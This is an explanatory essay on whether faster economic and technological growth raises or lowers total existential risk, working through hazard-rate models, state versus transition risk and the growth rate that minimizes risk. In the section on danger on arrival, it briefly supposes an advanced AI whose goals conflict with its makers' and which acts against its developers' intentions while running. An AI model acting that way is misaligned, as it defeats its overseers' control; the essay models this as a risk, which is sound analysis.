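# Does Faster Economic and Technological Growth Lower Total Existential Risk?

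## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct, or suffers a loss of welfare as complete and permanent as extinction. Technology can raise or lower this risk. Advances in physics led to nuclear weapons, and advances in biology may let more people engineer dangerous pathogens. But biology also led to vaccines, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) suggest in *Existential Risk and Growth* that even progress in game theory may have made nuclear war less likely. A rich society can also afford precautions that a poor one can't. So it is not obvious whether faster growth makes human survival more or less likely overall.

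Many people who worry about the long-term future conclude that the world should slow down. They argue that the inventions of the last century raised the danger and that the next ones may raise it further, so it would be better if those came later or never. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, made a case of this kind in 2023 when it called for a pause in AI development. Others take the opposite view, as Aschenbrenner does in *The Risks of Stagnation*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." Nuclear arsenals already exist, and every year spent alongside them is another year in which someone might use them. If better technology or greater wealth would eventually make the world safe, then delay only prolongs the exposure.

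Even if every factual claim in that paragraph is true, which side is right depends on how the danger adds up over time. Working that out requires some definitions.

### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. The first would not be an existential catastrophe under this definition if the survivors eventually recovered. Nick Bostrom's looser definition, which Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable future development. A comfortable but permanently stunted civilization might meet Bostrom's definition but would not meet Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, so estimates based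 on the two definitions aren't strictly comparable.

The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given survival so far. The hazard rate for the year 2200, for example, is the danger facing a civilization that has reached 2200, however likely it was to get there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only human-made dangers. They leave out natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, because the natural hazard seems tiny by comparison. They cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on the historical record and the survival of other mammal species, that it is less than one in 870,000 per year.

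Cumulative risk, written X, is the hazard rate added up over time. On a graph of the hazard rate against the date, it is the area under the curve. The probability of survival, S, follows from it:

S = e^(−X)

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, roughly the present-day figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and stays there for a century. Then the hazards add up to X = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and the chance of survival is S = e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%. Multiplying together the yearly chances of survival, 0.999 for each of the hundred years, gives nearly the same number, but adding up the hazards is more convenient.

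X is a cumulative hazard and can be larger than 1, so it is not a probability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) converts a hazard of 1% a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year, into an 11% chance of catastrophe, and a 75% chance of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. When X is 1, the chance of survival is about 37%. Lowering X by 0.1 always multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.105, so it would raise that 37% to roughly 41%.

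### Why the danger has to fall toward zero

If a hazard of 0.1% a year continues for 1,000 years, the chance of survival falls to 37%, even though the risk over a single century may sound tolerable. After 10,000 years the chance is about 0.005%, or one in 22,000. A hazard a hundred times smaller would take a hundred times longer to lower the chance of survival by the same amount. With any constant hazard above zero, X grows without limit and S approaches zero. Thorstad uses a version of this model with a constant risk per century. At 20% a century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, and at 0.1% a century, nearly a thousand more centuries.

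Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if X, the sum of the hazard rate over an endless future, is finite. For that, the hazard rate must fall fast enough. The table shows four hypothetical paths for the hazard rate, all starting at 0.1% a year, where t is the number of years from now.

| Path of the hazard rate | Survival after 100 years | Survival after 10,000 years | Survival forever |
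|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90.5% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Slow fall: 1/(1,000 + t) | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Faster fall: 1,000/(1,000 + t)² | 91.3% | 40.3% | 36.8% |
| Falls by 1% of its value every year | 93.9% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

In the slow fall, the hazard rate goes to zero, but catastrophe is still certain eventually because the small yearly risks add up to an infinite total. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, X is infinite if the hazard rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and finite if it shrinks in proportion to t raised to any power less than −1.

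The four paths also look much alike over the first hundred years, so knowing only that humanity had survived that century would tell someone almost nothing about which path the world was on. But the answer to the question about growth depends on the path. Where X is infinite, a change in the pace of growth can alter the date of the catastrophe, but it can alter the chance of escaping one only if it makes X finite.

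### The time of perils

The hope that the hazard will fall takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils", which now stands for a temporary period of high hazard, after which risk falls toward zero. *Pale blue dot* (Sagan, 1994) describes civilizations on many planets that discover science and soon afterwards acquire the means to destroy themselves. Some get through this period safely and others perish. Parfit similarly wrote, "We live during the hinge of history," in a passage quoted in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020), and went on to say that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries.

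Neither passage is an argument for faster growth. The lucky civilizations Sagan describes survive because they "place limits on what may and what must not be done," which sounds much more like regulation than growth.

The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In the terms above, that is a cumulative risk of about 0.18, or a little over 0.2% a year if the hazard is spread evenly over the eighty years from 2020. If the hazard stayed at that level, humanity would last less than 450 years on average. So anyone who accepts an estimate like Ord's and still expects a long future must believe the hazard will fall.

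That is a reason to hope for a time of perils, but it isn't evidence that there is one. Thorstad defines the hypothesis as the claim that risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives, and argues that it lacks good support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that its supporters have mostly asserted it. But EA Forum's *Time of perils* reports the researcher Carl Shulman's view that the period will probably last only a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will make people immune to natural disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add an economic argument that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety.

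How low the risk must go depends on what the hypothesis is meant to show. In Thorstad's version with three perilous centuries at 20% risk each, humanity has a 51% chance of surviving them. If the risk then drops to a constant 0.1% a century, the survivors can expect nearly a thousand more centuries, which is a very long future by most standards. But X is still infinite when the risk stays constant, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner need a hazard that keeps falling.

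### What "faster growth" can mean

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe technology with a single index, the technology level A, which rises at a growth rate g. Each level represents a combination of technologies, which might include both a widespread ability to engineer pathogens and better ways of detecting new diseases. If g is 2% a year, "faster growth" could mean several different changes.

The smallest is a brief rise in the technology level above its usual path, after which it returns to where it would have been anyway. Later developments arrive no sooner, so X changes only through the hazard during the interval, which could be higher or lower than usual.

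In a leap forward, technology jumps by about 22%, which is ten years' worth of growth, and then continues to grow at 2% a year. Civilization skips those ten years and stays ten years ahead of its old schedule.

In a temporary acceleration, civilization passes through those levels too, only faster. If growth doubles to 4% for ten years and then returns to 2%, the world gets through twenty years of development in ten and ends up ten years ahead. A leap is the extreme case, in which civilization spends no time at the intermediate levels.

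If growth speeds up permanently, technology keeps getting further ahead of where it would otherwise have been. At 4% a year, it reaches in one century the level that 2% growth would reach in two.

Stagnation is the opposite extreme, in which technology stays at its present level forever. If that level carries any danger, the hazard is constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. Stagnation differs from a pause, after which development resumes and the same technologies arrive later.

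In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord uses similar terms for the whole course of human history. An "advancement" moves the entire future earlier by a fixed amount, and a "speed-up" compresses it, so that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101. Their opposites are delays and slow-downs. Ord suspects that many apparent speed-ups are only advancements. For example, farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably brought forward something that was going to happen anyway. Ord guesses that moving all of progress forward by one year might take an effort comparable to a year's work by everyone alive, and that realistic opportunities are more like days. If so, most real decisions about growth concern small, temporary accelerations rather than permanent ones.

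All of these changes are sector-neutral, meaning that they speed up dangerous and protective technologies equally, which real policies often don't do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about sector-neutral changes. They grant that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

How an acceleration affects X also depends on where the danger comes from. State risk depends on the level of technology and lasts as long as that level does, like the danger from a standing nuclear arsenal. Transition risk, or step risk, comes from developing or introducing new technology, like the danger of switching on an AI whose effects nobody can predict. Moving faster shortens exposure to state risk, but it does not necessarily reduce transition risk and can increase it.

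### How the debate developed

Worries about growth and survival go back at least to *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report. The idea that speed might help is more recent. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state and step risks to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit Bostrom with noting informally there that faster progress can shorten a dangerous period. But according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of the book, Bostrom mostly did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware, because he thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI itself.

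Economists then modeled the trade-off. In 2016 Charles Jones showed that people who grow richer may come to prefer safety to further growth. Aschenbrenner extended this work in a preliminary draft, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019). In his 2020 paper of the same title, the hazard rises and then falls as society gets richer. Faster growth during the time of perils raises the risk at first but improves the long-run odds of survival. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Jones and Aschenbrenner, arguing that if societies are right to care more about safety as they get richer, safety may deserve more weight than accelerating growth.

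In their 2024 paper, Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell replaced the 2020 model and concluded that a sector-neutral acceleration typically lowers cumulative risk, unless policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself adds enough danger. They changed their main claim when they rewrote the paper again in December 2025. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) now argue that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high." Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the rewritten paper, they add that the safest rate can be finite, because faster growth may raise transition risk. The revised claim rules out permanent stagnation as the safest course wherever some state risk exists, but it leaves open whether the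 world is now growing more slowly or faster than the safest rate.

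## When danger depends on how advanced technology is

The simplest argument for acceleration treats all human-made existential risk as state risk. In the model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from, the hazard rate δ depends on the technology level A and on nothing else. The argument has four premises:

1. Each technology level has its own hazard rate, which is always above zero and may be higher or lower than the rate at the level before.
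2. Technology will keep advancing without limit and will pass through every level once, whatever its speed.
3. Moving faster shortens the time spent at a level but leaves the hazard rate at that level unchanged.
4. At advanced levels the hazard falls toward zero, quickly enough for the total risk to be finite.

If all four are true, moving faster always makes survival more likely.

### Adding up risk by level instead of by year

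One way to calculate cumulative risk is to add up the hazard rate year by year. Since technology passes through each level once, another way is to multiply the hazard rate at each level by the time spent there and add up the results.

Let Ȧ (read "A-dot") be the speed at which the index A rises, in points per year. At five points a year, one point takes a fifth of a year. In general, a small step dA takes dA/Ȧ years, and the risk borne during that step is δ(A) × dA/Ȧ. Adding up all the steps gives

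X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

The first integral runs over time, from today onward, and the second runs over technology levels, from today's level upward. This change of variables doesn't alter the total, but it makes the effect of speed easy to see, because speed now appears only in the denominator. Doubling the speed over some range of levels halves the risk from that range and doesn't change the risk from other levels.

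Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year while the index rises from 100 to 200. If the index rises one point a year, each point adds 0.001 to cumulative risk, so X = 0.1 and the chance of surviving this period is 90.5%. At two points a year, each point takes six months and adds 0.0005, so X falls to 0.05 and the chance of survival rises to 95.1%. Whatever happens afterward, the faster rise multiplies the chance of long-run survival by about 1.05, unless that chance was already zero.

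The same reasoning applies to growth rates. At 2% a year, technology takes about 35 years to double, and at 4% it takes about 17. A permanent change from 2% to 4% would halve the risk during each doubling and so halve X. A civilization that had a 60% chance of surviving forever would then have a 77% chance.

Smaller accelerations have much smaller effects. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out what would happen if technology suddenly leapt ahead by ten years' worth of growth. In their simulation, the hazard rate would otherwise have climbed from 0.1% to about 0.12% a year over those ten years. Skipping them removes about 0.011 from X and raises the chance of survival from 65% to roughly 65.7%. (The 65% depends on a safety policy that the simple model leaves out, but that policy has not yet begun during the ten years in question.)

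### A higher hazard sooner and a lower total

That leap immediately raises the hazard rate by about a fifth. This isn't a reason to avoid the leap, because the world would have reached that rate anyway and now has fewer dangerous years to get through.

A longer example shows that the early years can be misleading. Suppose technology passes through three stages. At the original speed, each stage lasts fifty years, and the hazard rate is 0.1% a year in the first, 0.3% in the second and 0.05% in the third. After that the danger is negligible. If technology moves twice as fast, each stage lasts twenty-five years.

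| Years from now | Chance of having survived, original speed | Chance of having survived, double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 75 | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| 100 | 81.9% | 89.4% |
| 150 and after | 79.9% | 89.4% |

The faster world enters the most dangerous stage twenty-five years earlier than the slower one, and its cumulative risk is then higher until about year 70. After fifty years, acceleration has doubled the cumulative risk, but it halves the total risk over the whole future.

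Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the "illusion of risky growth." They point out that it reverses the usual connection between caution and concern for the distant future. In the example, people who care only about the next fifty years have a good reason to slow down, while people who care about humanity's long-run survival should want to speed up.

This reasoning does not apply to a temporary rise in the technology level, because it does not shorten the time spent at the dangerous levels ahead. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year at the usual level and 0.12% at the higher one, a year at the higher level adds 0.0002 to X. Once the hazard rate has passed its peak, a temporary rise would lower X.

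### When catastrophe is certain anyway

The fourth premise may be false. If X is infinite, a temporary acceleration can't make survival possible, because it removes only a finite amount of risk from an infinite total.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine the two cases into one argument. Either advanced technology eventually makes the world safe enough for survival to be possible, in which case acceleration improves the odds, or it doesn't, in which case acceleration can't make them worse. So in this model, someone who cares only about the probability of surviving forever doesn't need to know which case is true.

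A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite total hazard finite. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A, so that it is 0.1% a year when A is 1,000, and suppose A rises by one point every year. The hazard rate approaches zero, but too slowly to keep the total finite, so catastrophe is certain. Doubling the pace to two points a year doesn't help, because half of an infinite total is still infinite. But if A grows by 0.1% a year, it starts out rising at the same one point a year and then speeds up without limit. The total hazard, X, is then exactly 1, and the chance of surviving forever is about 37%. If the hazard rate never falls below some minimum, such as 0.01% a year, no growth rate is high enough to make the total finite.

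Stagnation makes X infinite even in a world that could have become safe. Much of the earlier economic research missed this because it studied settings in which stagnation is perfectly safe, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in the 2025 version of their paper.

This result is about stopping forever, however. 2PM uses it to argue against technological pauses in general, but a temporary pause adds only a finite amount of risk. Ten years at 0.1% a year add 0.01 to X, which would lower a 65% chance of survival to about 64.4%. In this model, a pause has no benefit to offset that reduction, but the reduction is far smaller than the certain catastrophe that follows from stopping forever.

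Returning to an earlier level of technology is no safer than stagnating. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then than now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, heavily polluting industrialization and biotechnological dangers again. If such resets kept happening, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe. With a 5% chance of catastrophe in each, for example, civilization would have a 60% chance of surviving ten replays and less than a 1% chance of surviving a hundred.

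A world that kept its 1924 technology could not be expected to last forever if its hazard rate was above zero, but it might last a very long time. This points to a weakness in the argument from the two cases. Even if catastrophe is certain, so that acceleration can't make it more likely, acceleration can still make it come sooner.

If the same hundred-year stretch at 0.1% a year led to a permanent hazard rate of 0.5% a year instead of to safety, humanity could expect to survive for about 276 more years at the original speed. Crossing the stretch twice as fast would reduce that to about 239 years, because humanity would reach the more dangerous period earlier.

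Whether those 37 years matter depends on what people want from the future. In the comments on Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Benjamin Todd asked whether the expected number of future lives mattered more than the chance of surviving indefinitely. Even if extinction is inevitable, humanity might have tens of millions of years left, and extending that time could still be very valuable. Aschenbrenner replied that a future in which humanity lasts a very long time is worth far more than one that is bound to end in catastrophe, but agreed that a long, finite future needed more thought.

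Some rough numbers support Aschenbrenner's reply. If the stretch leads to safety, crossing it twice as fast raises the chance of survival by 4.6 percentage points. With a natural hazard of less than one in 870,000 a year, survivors would have at least 870,000 more years on average, so the faster crossing adds about 40,000 expected years. If it doesn't lead to safety, speeding up loses 37 years. Speeding up would therefore be justified even if the chance that the stretch leads to safety were only about one in a thousand. But this calculation counts a year in the distant future as much as a year in this century. People who give much less weight to the distant future could reasonably prefer to go slowly.

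### Does technology set the hazard, and will the hazard fall?

The model doesn't show that the hazard will fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if technological progress has raised the hazard so far, the model's case for speeding up rests on the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They then argue that richer societies will buy more safety. Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary.

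Even if the hazard eventually falls, it may first rise very high. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* described a world that faces little risk today but has to climb a "risk mountain" before it reaches safety. The commenter suggested that stagnation might be better if the mountain is high enough.

Stagnation can't be better than crossing the mountain if the goal is to survive forever. Suppose the mountain has a cumulative risk of 3, which gives humanity a 5% chance of getting across. Stagnation at a risk of 0.1% a year gives no chance of surviving forever. But for about the first 3,000 years, a stagnant world would be more likely to still exist than one that had made the crossing, and it is not obviously foolish to prefer those better odds to a 5% chance of permanent safety. This is an objection to crossing the mountain at all, though.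 If humanity is going to cross it anyway, crossing quickly is still better in the model.

The first premise, that the level of technology alone determines the hazard, is also doubtful. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh says in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that the chance of extinction depends on the balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Two worlds with the same overall level of technology could face very different dangers if one had invested more in defense. A single index can represent both dangerous capability and defense only if they always rise together, and they may not.

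What people do with the technology they have also matters. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft tied the hazard to how many consumer goods are produced rather than to the state of knowledge. Alex HT, a commenter on Aschenbrenner's post, explained the idea with synthetic biology. Understanding it isn't dangerous in itself, but many laboratories producing exotic organisms could be. Alex HT thought AI might be different, because once people know how to build a dangerous system, it may not matter much whether they build one or a hundred. When the danger comes from use, it can keep growing after discovery has stopped.

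### Would a halt freeze the hazard?

The stagnation result assumes that if technology stops, the hazard rate stays exactly where it is. In practice it could rise or fall.

In *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, Manheim (2025) argues that a halt could leave society worse off. He agrees with Lewis Anslow that the "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration" is a fallacy, and attributes it to the assumption that if technology stays the same, society will too. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, unintentionally increased coal use where they delayed nuclear plants, because growing economies still needed electricity. Similarly, Manheim argues, halting AI progress today would not undo the effects of existing systems. Businesses would keep finding new uses for them and automating more work, and AI-assisted disinformation would continue.

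These examples show that a halt can cause harm, but not that it raises existential risk. The harm from coal was environmental damage, and the harms from current AI in Manheim's essay are mostly social and economic. In the nuclear case, only one technology slowed down while the rest of the economy grew, which is quite different from general stagnation.

Manheim describes the choice as a "risk-risk tradeoff," in which standing still and moving forward are both dangerous, and neither is always more so. Manheim doesn't claim that the fallacy settles the matter in favor of speed. People who accept that stagnation is risky can still disagree about whether to accelerate, favor protective technologies over dangerous ones, or shut down AI development altogether. This conclusion is weaker than the one Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw from their simplest model, and it seems the right one for anyone who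 doubts that model's premises.

The hazard might also fall during a halt. Alex HT pointed out that safety work, for example on clean energy or on relations between the United States and China, might continue after other progress stopped, and that the hazard could then decline toward zero. In Gan's scenario for advanced AI, a lab that devotes all its computing power to safety research can halve the hazard from its models in about three months. Knowledge about safety still advances during a pause of that kind, so it isn't stagnation in the simple model's sense, and the model gives little reason to oppose it.

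A halt would also remove whatever danger comes from research itself. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's post, Issa Rice argued that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard should drop close to zero, since nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. Rice started with Ord's estimates, which put human-made existential risk at about 19% over the next hundred years. Rice then left out future AI and unforeseen dangers and lowered the figure for engineered pandemics, which reduced the total to between 0.3% and 4%.

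Trammell replied that most of the 19% came from technologies that Ord expected later in the century, so it was not the hazard today. Trammell supposed that the current hazard was 1% a century and guessed that most of it came from things that already existed, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, rather than from ongoing research. Stopping growth might then lower it only to about 0.8%. When Rice asked where the 0.8% came from, Trammell explained that he had chosen it to put a number on "most."

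Neither of them had measured how much of the present danger comes from research, which greatly affects how long a stagnant civilization could expect to last. At a risk of 0.8% a century, it could expect to last about 12,500 years. At Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later figure of 0.1% a year, it could expect only 1,000.

Rice also compared the problem to deciding whether to walk or run through the rain. Running helps if the rain is falling, because a runner spends less time in it. But if the drops hung motionless in the air, a runner would hit as many as a walker.

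## When danger depends on how fast technology changes

Rice's motionless raindrops illustrate transition risk well. Faster growth brings the dangerous steps closer together but doesn't let anyone avoid them. This might leave the total risk unchanged or make each step more dangerous.

### Balls from an urn

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls do some harm, and black balls by default destroy the civilization that draws them. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, but it doesn't know how many the urn contains and can't put a ball back. Pitsuwan's 2022 paper *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk* takes the analogy to mean that a civilization that keeps drawing will eventually draw something that could destroy it.

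Suppose each of the next hundred balls has a 0.5% chance of being black. The chance of surviving all hundred draws is 0.995^100, or about 61%. If people draw one ball a year, the danger is 0.5% a year for a century. If they draw two a year, it is about 1% a year for fifty years, and the chance of survival is still 61%. To improve that chance, people have to leave some balls in the urn. If they stopped after twenty draws, it would be about 90%.

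The urn illustrates transition risk only if a black ball does its damage when someone draws it. Bostrom's example of a black ball is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from common materials. Such a weapon might not destroy the world on the day of its discovery, but it would be a state risk, because every year spent with it would bring another chance of disaster.

Jones's 2016 paper, *Life and Growth*, contains a similar model called "Russian roulette." Each time people do research, there is a small, fixed chance that the result kills everyone. Otherwise, consumption rises by a fixed percentage. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, a given proportional increase in technology is equally dangerous in this model however quickly it happens. If every doubling carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, for example, the risk is the same whether the doubling takes 35 years at 2% growth or 17 years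 at 4%. Humanity then has a 60% chance of surviving ten doublings, and its chance of survival falls toward zero as the doublings continue.

People in Jones's model can choose to stop taking the risk, and whether they do depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose that life has a value of 0 at the level of consumption where it is barely worth living, and that its value can never exceed 1. Each doubling of consumption closes half of the remaining gap but carries a 5% chance of death. At eight times the minimum consumption, life has a value of 0.875. Another doubling would raise that to 0.9375, or 0.891 after allowing for the risk, so the gamble is just worth taking. The next doubling would raise it to 0.969, or 0.920 after allowing for the risk, so people stop because they already have 0.9375.

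In Russian roulette, the speed of technological development doesn't affect the odds of survival, and humanity can survive only if development stops. This is almost the reverse of the case where all danger is state risk, in which faster development improves the odds and stopping makes catastrophe certain.

### Danger on arrival and danger that stays

If all development stopped tomorrow, transition risk would disappear and state risk would remain.

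Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. They concluded that it wouldn't. If they had been wrong, the catastrophe would have happened within moments. Once the test was over, that danger was gone. Waiting another year would have made the test safer only if the physicists had used the year to check their work. A nuclear arsenal, by contrast, stays dangerous even if nobody improves its warheads for decades.

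Biology can produce both kinds of danger. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a virology lab working at the frontier of research as an example of transition risk. Releasing an engineered organism is another, if nobody knows beforehand how it will behave. But research can also leave behind methods that many people could use to engineer a pathogen, and they would still have that ability after the research stopped.

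The arrival of the first AI system more capable than people could be the most important transition. If the system's goals conflicted with those of its makers, the outcome might depend on what happened soon after they switched it on. Gan adds a danger that lasts for as long as people keep a system running, since each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. In Gan's scenario, half of the hazard at full speed comes from advancing to stronger models and half from operating the current one. That even split is an assumption, and a different one could change whether it is better to hurry. People who agree about how dangerous a technology is can therefore reach different conclusions about speed if they have different views of when the danger occurs.

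### The pace exponent

In the urn example, drawing twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, but other relationships are possible. The pace exponent, written ζ (zeta), measures how steeply transition risk per year rises with the speed of development. In the urn example, ζ is 1. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk.

The effect on total risk follows in one step. Yearly risk is proportional to speed^ζ, and the time needed to cover a fixed stretch of technology is proportional to 1/speed. Multiplying them gives

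total transition risk ∝ speed^(ζ−1)

So acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed over a given period. At the original speed, the period has a cumulative risk of 0.1, which gives a 90.5% chance of survival.

| Pace exponent ζ | Yearly risk is multiplied by | Cumulative risk at double speed | Chance of getting through |
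|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.071 | 93.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 90.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.141 | 86.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 81.9% |

When ζ is 0, the yearly risk doesn't depend on speed at all, which is the pure state risk of the previous section.

In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a second exponent to allow for the possibility that advanced technologies are more dangerous to develop than simple ones. This exponent affects the size of the total risk, but the effect of speed over any given stretch of technological progress still depends on ζ. If technology has long grown at a roughly constant rate, a faster pace can't explain a rise in transition risk. Anyone who thinks this risk has risen must then conclude, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, that each proportional advance has become more dangerous.

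### Why the exponent might be above or below 1

The exponent is 1 if every experiment carries its own fixed risk, whatever else is going on. There are good reasons to expect a higher exponent. A new weapon may be more dangerous if it arrives while governments are still coping with the last one. A faster pace also leaves less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

Pitsuwan's model shows how such learning could work. Generations decide in turn whether to use a technology that may be able to cause a catastrophe. If one generation uses it and nothing goes wrong, the next has more reason to believe it is safe. If a catastrophe happens, everyone afterward knows the technology is dangerous and avoids it. In the basic version, the catastrophe is temporary, so later generations can learn from it. Extinction would leave no later generations, so a civilization has to learn about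 existential dangers from smaller accidents and near misses.

As a made-up example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of experiment is dangerous. If it is, each run has a 1% chance of causing extinction and a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident that persuades everyone to stop. Running two experiments at the same time carries a total extinction risk of about 0.20%. Running them one after the other lowers the risk to about 0.15%, because a smaller accident in the first would prevent the second. If every doubling of the pace raised the total risk by a third, as it does here, ζ would be about 1.4.

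But slowing down helps here only because people stop after an accident. If they carried on, a longer gap between experiments would not protect them. In Pitsuwan's model, a successful experiment also encourages later generations to try again, even though the technology may be dangerous and the success may have been luck.

The exponent could also be below 1. If each new weapon unsettles relations between rival countries for ten years, two weapons that arrive together might cause one dangerous decade instead of two. The total risk would then be lower, as long as that decade was less than twice as dangerous as a decade with one new weapon.

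Shared safety measures can have a similar effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater to detect pandemics early, which reduces the risk from every biological experiment by the same proportion, however many are under way. At a fixed level of monitoring, the exponent would still be 1. But if society runs twenty experiments in ten years instead of twenty, it can spend twice as much on monitoring each year for the same total cost. If doubling the yearly budget cut the danger of each experiment by a third, the faster schedule would cut the total risk by a third.

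This doesn't work for equipment that each lab needs for itself. If the yearly budget stays the same, doubling the number of labs halves the protection each one has. So the same acceleration could lower the risk from experiments that share a monitoring system and raise the risk from those that depend on each lab's own precautions.

The overall exponent is therefore very uncertain. Jones, in the Russian roulette model, and Gan both set it at 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave it open, but none of them estimates it from data. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that acceleration can lower total risk at some exponents above 1 if society responds to the higher hazard by spending more on safety.

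### Slowing down and stopping

For transition risk, stopping technological development for good differs in kind from slowing it down, because only stopping prevents the later experiments from ever being run. A civilization that develops slowly will eventually run every experiment that a faster one would have run.

If ζ is 1, a given amount of technological progress carries the same total transition risk whether growth is 2%, 1% or even 0.01% a year, although the progress takes two hundred times as long at 0.01% as at 2%. But if growth stops permanently, there is no further transition risk. If ζ is 0.5, cutting the growth rate to a quarter would double the total risk, yet stopping growth permanently would still prevent any further risk. Slowing down brings the risk smoothly toward zero only if ζ is above 1.

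Someone who cares mainly about the next century has a reason to favor slower technological change even if ζ is 1, because fewer of the dangerous experiments would happen within that century. This would shift the risk to people born later rather than remove it.

If development resumes at its old speed after a temporary pause, people take the same steps at the same pace, only later, so the total transition risk is unchanged unless they learned something useful during the pause. If development resumes at a higher speed, the effect on risk depends on the exponent. In Gan's scenario for advanced AI, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the lab develops faster afterward. A twelve-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because the lab would spend less time at the dangerous later levels. But Gan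 warns that this result depends on step risk being proportional to speed. If step risk rose more steeply, the faster development after the pause could add risk.

Stopping development for good would always be the safest course if transition risk were the only danger, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, but some dangers would remain after development stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that compete to scale up a dangerous technology. In one version, the hazard stays at the highest level the firms have reached, even after the last one stops. With both kinds of risk, endless growth can't bring permanent safety either, unless later steps become less dangerous.

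### The growth rate that minimizes risk

When both risks are present, faster growth reduces one and may increase the other. A simple formula shows how they balance. It is an illustration, and the numbers used with it are not estimates. Let the yearly hazard rate be

δ = s + p·g^ζ

Here s is the state risk per year, g is the growth rate, and p sets the size of the transition risk. Suppose the danger lasts until technology has grown by a certain factor, and let D be the natural logarithm of that factor. Covering this distance takes D/g years, so cumulative risk is

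X = D(s/g + p·g^(ζ−1))

The first term in the brackets is state risk, which falls as growth speeds up. The second is transition risk, which rises with growth if ζ is above 1. Setting the derivative of X with respect to g to zero gives the growth rate with the lowest total:

g* = (s/(p(ζ−1)))^(1/ζ)

Suppose D = 2, so that technology has to become about 7.4 times as advanced, and suppose s = 0.001, p = 2.5 and ζ = 2. The safest growth rate is then 2% a year.

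| Growth rate | Years needed | State risk | Transition risk | Total X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 65.4% |
| 1% | 200 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77.9% |
| 2% | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 81.9% |
| 4% | 50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 77.9% |
| 8% | 25 | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 65.4% |

Raising growth from 1% to 2% makes survival more likely, but raising it to 4% undoes the improvement. At zero growth, the civilization never gets through the dangerous period.

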